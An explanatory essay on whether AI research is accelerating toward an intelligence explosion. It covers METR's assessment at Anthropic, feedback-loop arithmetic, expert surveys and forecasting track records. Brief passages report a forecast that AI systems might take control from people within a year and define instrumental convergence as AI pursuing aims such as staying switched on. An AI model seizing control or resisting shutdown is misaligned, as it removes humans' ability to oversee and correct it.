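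Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research group, puts the odds of an intelligence explosion at about even. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes between AI becoming able to do a larger share of the research and AI using less computing power for the tasks it has already taken over. An explosion needs both to happen fast enough, and more of one can't make up for too little of the other. Judging by recent trends, Tadepalli thinks that AI is probably taking on new tasks quickly enough, but that efficiency gains are borderline. Across many runs of the model with different plausible inputs, an explosion followed in 49%.

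As Tadepalli says, the model behind the 49% figure leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would stop an intelligence explosion. The figure is therefore not the overall chance of an explosion, and a reader who takes that possibility seriously would put the chance lower. Nearly half of the uncertainty in the result comes from one number, the rate at which the software behind the best models is becoming more efficient, and AI companies could publish that rate.

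### What the companies report

Most of the figures that AI companies publish measure activity rather than the speed of research. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI values these models, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up its research.

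Tests of particular skills are more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could make it run about 52 times as fast. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in six months. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. But Cunningham and colleagues note that models which beat people at optimisation problems still usually fail at complex debugging.

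Staff surveys are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, while technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its own staff, because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and people are bad at estimating their own productivity gains. In an earlier trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

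In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research and development AI was doing. By its own models' ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Narayanan welcomed the chart but denied that it signaled an approaching explosion. He argued that handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, that automating tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that even an automated process may not bring faster progress. The top level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean that AI does a task fully autonomously, was still at 0%.

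His precedent is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release new versions only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, where AI will do the tasks that people can specify clearly, and people will keep the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. The precedent is some evidence for his view, but a company selling software has to wait for customers to want a new feature, while a research team can test a training method without waiting for customers.

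METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 it doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post of early 2026, reports that it was doubling about every 3.5 months among more recent models, or roughly tenfold a year. In November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon at 27 hours. Progress was therefore very fast, but the doubling time did not shorten further during 2026. The figures come mainly from software tasks, and METR had to introduce harder tasks over time, so the doubling times may not be strictly comparable.

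### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR, an outside group that saw some of Anthropic's private data. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

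They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

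Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an estimate without the latest unreleased models came to 1.7, and that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump.

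METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of training a model without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

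Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of software progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which the models above need. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

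Readers can reasonably trust METR's honesty while treating its estimate as tentative. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. The guess of 80% deserves the least weight, because METR could not publish its reasons for it.

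Anthropic's view is close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the document Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

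### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speed-up. Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments have not sped up, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the software's, or between four and nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate of their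 required speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain from the latest internal models at about twelve times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because such surveys have done badly before. If the calculation is right, it also gives the sceptics some support, because making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace. On the same assumptions, making them a hundred times as fast would multiply the pace by between five and six, and by less once ideas became harder to find.

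The twelvefold figure also fails Cunningham and colleagues' test. If researchers account for half of research effort, making them twelve times as fast raises the total effort about 3.5 times. That increase is spread over at least 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it averages at most about 8% a point, roughly half of what a self-sustaining loop would need. But the latest points may have raised effort by far more than the earlier ones, because the staff's estimates went from four times to twelve between April and November.

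### Why both sides can accept the same data

AI that speeds up AI research can double the pace of progress without causing runaway growth. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement half as large. The original improvement is then followed by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to twice the original. In general, if each improvement brings another k times as large, and k is less than 1, the feedback multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − k).

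| Strength of the loop (k) | Pace it eventually produces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 | no limit |

If the loop is five to ten times too weak, as Naam claims, then k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop speeds up progress by a quarter at most. METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which makes k about 0.4. The true value could be higher, because a loop takes time to have its full effect and METR's measurements cover only a year, or lower, if the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate.

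Someone who doubts an explosion can accept everything METR found and conclude that Anthropic has moved to a faster but steady pace. *METR Time Horizons* points out a precedent for such a change, as scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, when AI could do little research. Someone who expects an explosion can agree that the loop was too weak in autumn 2026 but argue that k will pass 1 as AI takes over the remaining work.

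The rapid growth of k favours those who expect an explosion. k must have been close to zero at the start of 2025 if Cunningham and colleagues are right about the engineers of that time, and it may have reached 0.4 or more less than two years later. The best reply from those who doubt an explosion is that k may not keep growing this fast, because AI first took over the tasks that were easiest to specify and check. The remaining work includes choosing which problems are worth attempting and waiting for large experiments. If chips and researchers are strong complements, k could level off at 0.6 or 0.7 even with no people left in the process.

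### Observations that would separate them

Another year of progress at twice the old rate would be consistent with a loop of constant strength. If progress rose to three or four times the old rate, with computing power growing no faster than before, the loop's strength, k, would have to be at least 0.67. That would not prove that an explosion had begun, because a loop with a k of 0.8 raises the pace to five times the old rate and no further.

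A slowdown in chip supply or hiring would be a clearer test, because a self-sustaining acceleration by definition doesn't need other inputs to grow. If progress still sped up when AI companies ran short of chips, the sceptics would be wrong. If progress slowed in proportion to the shortage, AI would seem to be increasing what spending achieves, not sustaining the acceleration by itself. Shortages of power and capital or growing local opposition could cause such a slowdown. Americans stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

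Companies could learn more now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress, or running the same experiment more cheaply with AI systems as the researchers. Companies could also ask managers, at almost no cost, how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips would be a weak reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

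Progress on tasks that can't be checked automatically would also be informative, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of skills, including programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, while progress in messier fields lags. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. An acceleration confined to AI laboratories could still be an intelligence explosion in the narrow sense, but it would have to spread beyond them to be a singularity.

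### Whether it matters

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and increasingly doubts that this is the right question to argue about. He notes that AI is already better than people in many respects and will probably soon be much better in most or all of them. He writes in his introduction to the essay that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens first.

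The growth model partly supports him. With r at 0.8, the feedback loop weakens, but ten doublings of effort still make software 256 times as efficient within about ten years. The model also leaves out the improvements in chips that would happen over that time. Diminishing returns to self-improvement therefore don't imply that AI will stay near its present level.

Smith is probably right that the outcome could be similar whether progress is fast or slow, but he is wrong if he means that the speed makes little difference. The speed affects whether people can still foresee and steer what happens. Ten years would leave time for several rounds of legislation and many chances to notice that a safety method has failed, and one year would not. Cunningham and colleagues add that small differences between competitors could become enormous in so short a time, since a company a few months ahead would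 be several generations ahead.

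## How likely experts say it is

Researchers have polled AI experts about the future of their field since at least 2012. Most questions have been about when human-level AI will arrive, and only a few about an intelligence explosion. Experts have typically said an explosion is possible but unlikely within two years of human-level AI. Most groups surveyed put the chance of one within thirty years at 50% or higher.

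### Dates for human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that 170 of the 549 people contacted (31%) answered. Respondents estimated when a machine would exist that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the 29 respondents who ranked in the 100 most cited AI researchers, the median estimate for a 50% chance was 2050.

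AI Impacts began a longer series of surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 21% of those invited. The survey used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this happening by about 2060.

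| Poll | People who answered | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | about 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were nearly identical to those in 2022, so the thirteen-year drop came from a change in opinion or in who answered. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Opinion had earlier moved the other way. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 a different team resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and the respondents' combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

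The 2047 figure is older than it often looks, because the researchers answered the survey in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as the latest from a large expert survey and contrasts it with prediction markets and models based on computing power, which gave central dates in the 2030s.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) points out that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI solved such a problem within two years of the survey. The survey is a useful record of opinion at the end of 2024, but a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

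The best source for more recent opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Because the panel answers repeatedly, a change in its forecasts is more likely to reflect a real change of mind.

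In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Even chance of reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
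| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers don't fit together well. If the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, it is doubling roughly every seven months, and at that pace it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. Either the typical expert expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or many answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied.

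### Answers about an explosion

Müller and Bostrom also asked people to assume that human-level AI existed and estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterwards. AI Impacts asked two similar questions in 2016. The table shows the median answers.

| What would happen after human-level AI | Poll | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
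| Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions | Müller and Bostrom | 10% | 75% |
| Machines become vastly better than people at all professions | AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times | AI Impacts, 2016 | 20% | 80% |

When AI Impacts repeated its questions in 2022, the thirty-year figures were 60% for vastly better machines and 80% for much faster technology.

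AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 12% of those asked thought the argument "quite likely" to be correct, meaning a probability above 80%. Another 17% thought it likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, 24% thought it unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. In total, 50% thought it unlikely to some degree and 29% thought it likely. The balance had changed little by 2023, when just over half gave the argument about an even chance or better.

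The survey's 80% chance of tenfold acceleration allows thirty years, while the argument that drew so much doubt allows only five. Many researchers seem to expect a very large speed-up that arrives too slowly to count as an explosion.

All these answers assume human-level AI, so they estimate the conditional probability P(S|H), not the overall chance of a singularity. The median answers in 2022 were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060 and, if it arrives, a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years of that. Someone who gave both answers should put the chance of vastly better machines by 2090 at 30% or more.

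In a newer study, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about a smaller speed-up, in which the rate of AI progress more than triples, so that each year brings as much improvement as the previous three had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median probability of this happening in the next few years as 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI already beat human researchers at month-long projects.

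That is surprisingly low. Chan and colleagues' argument for an explosion begins with AI that can do the research, and these forecasters thought that even then a threefold speed-up would probably not follow. But the groups were tiny. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so two more people could have changed it a lot. The forecasters also answered more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

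LEAP has covered the same mechanism. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the panel's fourth round was about how AI would affect AI research and the companies that do it, because some experts think this could lead to an explosion of capabilities. Splitting the question into parts that can be checked later is sensible, since nobody can score a forecast of an "explosion" without an agreed definition. But a forecaster could get every part right and still be wrong about whether the loop sustains itself.

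### How the wording moves the answers

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts in these surveys more than any other difference in wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second gave a 50% chance by 2116.

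These dates can't both be right, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that automating labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A more likely explanation is that "every task" is abstract, while "all occupations" makes people think of surgeons, plumbers and primary school teachers, and how hard each would be to replace.

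Neither question is obviously better. Someone who quotes 2047 as the experts' view has chosen one of two answers 69 years apart, and the later one, 2116, gets much less attention.

AI Impacts also asked the question in two ways. Some people gave the number of years until the probability of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The second group's answers implied later dates, although both groups were describing the same thing. AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers, so its headline date is partly a compromise between them.

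Wording doesn't always matter so much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the 2023 survey used four different questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

One widely repeated result from LEAP came from a misread question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI could write prize-winning novels, finish years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer. Early summaries reported that the average expert gave this a 23% chance. But a critic pointed out that panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even though they saw no chance of a majority choosing it.

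Other surveys cover different questions. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of its members, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Someone who thinks so could still expect a new method to produce it by 2040. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggested that long-term threats to humanity were not the main worry for most of them. Answers to an open question like this reflect what comes to mind first, and someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation because it is already happening.

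### What a median hides

Respondents to the 2016 survey disagreed widely. The median probability they gave for vastly better machines within two years was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. For much faster technological progress within two years, the middle half ran from 5% to 50%. Those ranges cover most of the positions in the debate, from people who think an intelligence explosion is hardly worth discussing to people who think it is as likely as not.

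Estimated dates vary even more. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for an even chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people gave very distant years. Of the 170 respondents, 28 said the probability would never reach 90%. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and had presumably read much of the same research.

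The combined date also depends on how analysts put the answers together. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the two steps, both of which involve judgement. Each respondent supplies only three points, so the analyst first has to fit a curve through them and then combine thousands of curves into one.

When experts are split into camps, one person's change of mind can move the combined forecast by decades. Suppose five researchers are certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2035, and five are certain that it will arrive in 2100. Their average probability reaches 50% in 2035. If one person switches from 2035 to 2100, the average reaches only 40% in 2035 and does not pass 50% until 2100, which is 65 years later. Nobody in the group expected human-level AI to arrive between those dates. Real opinion is less neatly divided, but a combined forecast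 can still fall on a middle date that few experts believe in.

### Who declines to answer

Response rates to the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. The 85% who didn't reply in 2023 could in principle reverse almost any result. If half of those who replied hold a given opinion, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

The extremes are very unlikely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* tested for this kind of bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Such a test only works for things the organisers can look up, such as where researchers work or how often others cite them, so it can't detect whether those who find the subject silly delete the invitation.

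The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's poll, which left it with one fewer sceptic. He told them that he would not think of answering such a biased questionnaire, and that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. But people who consider the matter urgent might just as often be too busy to answer, particularly if they work at an AI company, so we can't be sure which way the missing answers would shift the result.

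Survey results also depend on how people come to take part. Epoch AI describes the people who entered one survey about AI progress in 2025 as roughly "junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040" (HLMI is another name for human-level AI). Half of them expected it by 2030, seventeen years earlier than AI Impacts' much larger sample did. People who enjoy forecasting AI may be better at it, but they are also more likely to have become interested because they expected something dramatic.

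### Who counts as an expert

Müller and Bostrom's results depended more on which experts they polled than on any other decision they made. One of their four groups was people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (human-level AI). These attendees gave a median 90% chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of human-level AI, compared with 50% among the most cited researchers. They also replied at a much higher rate (65% against 29%) and made up 72 of the 170 respondents, so they had a large influence on the combined figure of 75%.

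Neither group is clearly the better one to rely on. The conference-goers had thought about the question for longer, but mostly because they already took the idea seriously. The highly cited researchers knew more about how AI systems worked in 2012, but many had probably never studied the arguments about runaway self-improvement. Many experts may still be unfamiliar with such arguments. In a more recent survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the best-known ideas in AI safety. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

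Few people have all the knowledge needed to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion well. Machine learning researchers know which experiments are slow, and economists know how quickly ideas become harder to find in other industries. Superforecasters know how to turn vague evidence into a probability, but their track records come mainly from questions that were settled within about a year. Employees of the leading AI companies have seen the data that METR could not publish, but they have money and reputations at stake. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts expected slower progress than the leaders of those companies do.

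Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in an autumn 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is good evidence that the worry has spread well beyond a few campaigners, but weak evidence of how likely the researchers think an intelligence explosion is, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance may want to slow down as much as someone who gives it 80%. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies, and a researcher who wants companies to take a little more time may not want a ban.

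The public holds similar views. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Pollsters worded the question differently in each poll, which probably explains part of the 22-point range.

Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The survey can't show which belief came first. People may support fast development because they think nobody can stop it, or they may find it easier to call human-level AI inevitable when they want it.

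### One group's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes dated probabilities and explains each change. Readers can therefore see how a few people who expect an intelligence explosion respond to evidence, which they can't learn from a survey of strangers every few years.

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within a year. Many readers took 2027 as the group's prediction. In a note added that November, the group explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year, and that its median dates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think a later date is more likely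 than not.

The later forecasts use several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for the scenario, with medians somewhat later |
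| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo gives an even chance of an automated coder by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves that date to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Lifland and Kokotajlo had moved their forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change to new measurements of AI's time horizon and to a new Claude model, which impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut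 his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue, and its dates were slightly earlier.

The largest change came in November, less than three months later, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

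The group deserves credit for publishing the 4% figure, and a forecaster who sees something that surprising should revise the forecast. But the new dates inherit the weaknesses of METR's estimate, including METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues checked their result with several simpler methods, which gave dates from 2027 to mid-2028. Some of those methods also relied on figures from Anthropic or on its employees' estimates of their own productivity, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had used separate evidence.

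The forecast is also weaker than its headline that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all". A 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work is close to even odds. The forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Chalmers would call such a slowdown a motivational defeater, and the group is urging companies and governments to bring one about by pausing or slowing their work.

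Other forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon and thought AI systems might take control from people within six to twelve months. The round-up also covers many sceptics. Most of these forecasters were reacting to the same report and to one another, so their revisions should count for much less than independent revisions would.

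## How well past forecasts have done

For most of AI's history, the best-known forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did, but since about 2022 it has improved faster than most of them predicted. Forecasts of a singularity come from the same field, so its record matters when judging a claim to be 95% sure about one.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance isn't wrong if the day stays dry, so meteorologists needed a way to mark probabilities. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what people now call the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the square of the difference:

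Brier score = (p − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if such events happen 70% of the time | Average if they happen 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.294 | 0.010 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.210 | 0.094 |
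| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the event happens, the 99% forecaster beats the 70% forecaster by 0.09. When it doesn't, the 99% forecaster loses by 0.49, which is more than the advantage gained from five successes. In the long run, saying 99% therefore scores better than saying 70% only if the events happen more than about 85% of the time. People who say 99% about things that happen 70% of the time would score better by saying 50% every time.

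A Brier score requires a probability and a clear outcome by a certain date, and most forecasts about AI lack at least one of these. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. But the report doesn't give probabilities for its predictions, so we can't tell whether a success rate of 48% is good. That rate would be excellent if the writers thought each prediction had an even chance of coming true, but poor if they were sure of them all.

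### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

Predicted dates for human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years, but they also clustered. Of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13% would have fallen in that ten-year window. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong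 during their career.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a mistake involving one column of their spreadsheet, which recorded how a prediction was justified rather than who made it. "Expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition, without further reasons. Kurzweil and Good therefore each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert, depending on whether they gave reasons for a particular prediction. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

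Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The people trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic, and other AI researchers were much less so, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table can't show which group was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived by any of the predicted dates that had passed, and the other dates were still in the future.

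The cluster remains after the correction, but it also has a more innocent explanation, which is that people who think human-level AI is a century away have little reason to publish a date. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but the whole survey seems to have entered the collection as a single prediction. The collection may therefore reflect the views of people who like making predictions more than what researchers believed.

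Armstrong and Sotala found an "uncanny similarity" between current predictions and 15 that had already failed. Some of that similarity was unavoidable, because only short-range predictions could have failed already. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 42 years.

Their theoretical reason for distrusting the dates is stronger. Research on expertise shows that experts do best when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns this every day, while someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may learn it only once in a career.

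### The Maes-Garreau law

Another explanation for optimistic dates is that people expect technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had looked at people who publicly predicted that we would upload our minds to computers, and found that each expected it around their own seventieth birthday.

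If the Maes-Garreau law applied to human-level AI, young forecasters would expect a long wait and old ones a short wait. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait and found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

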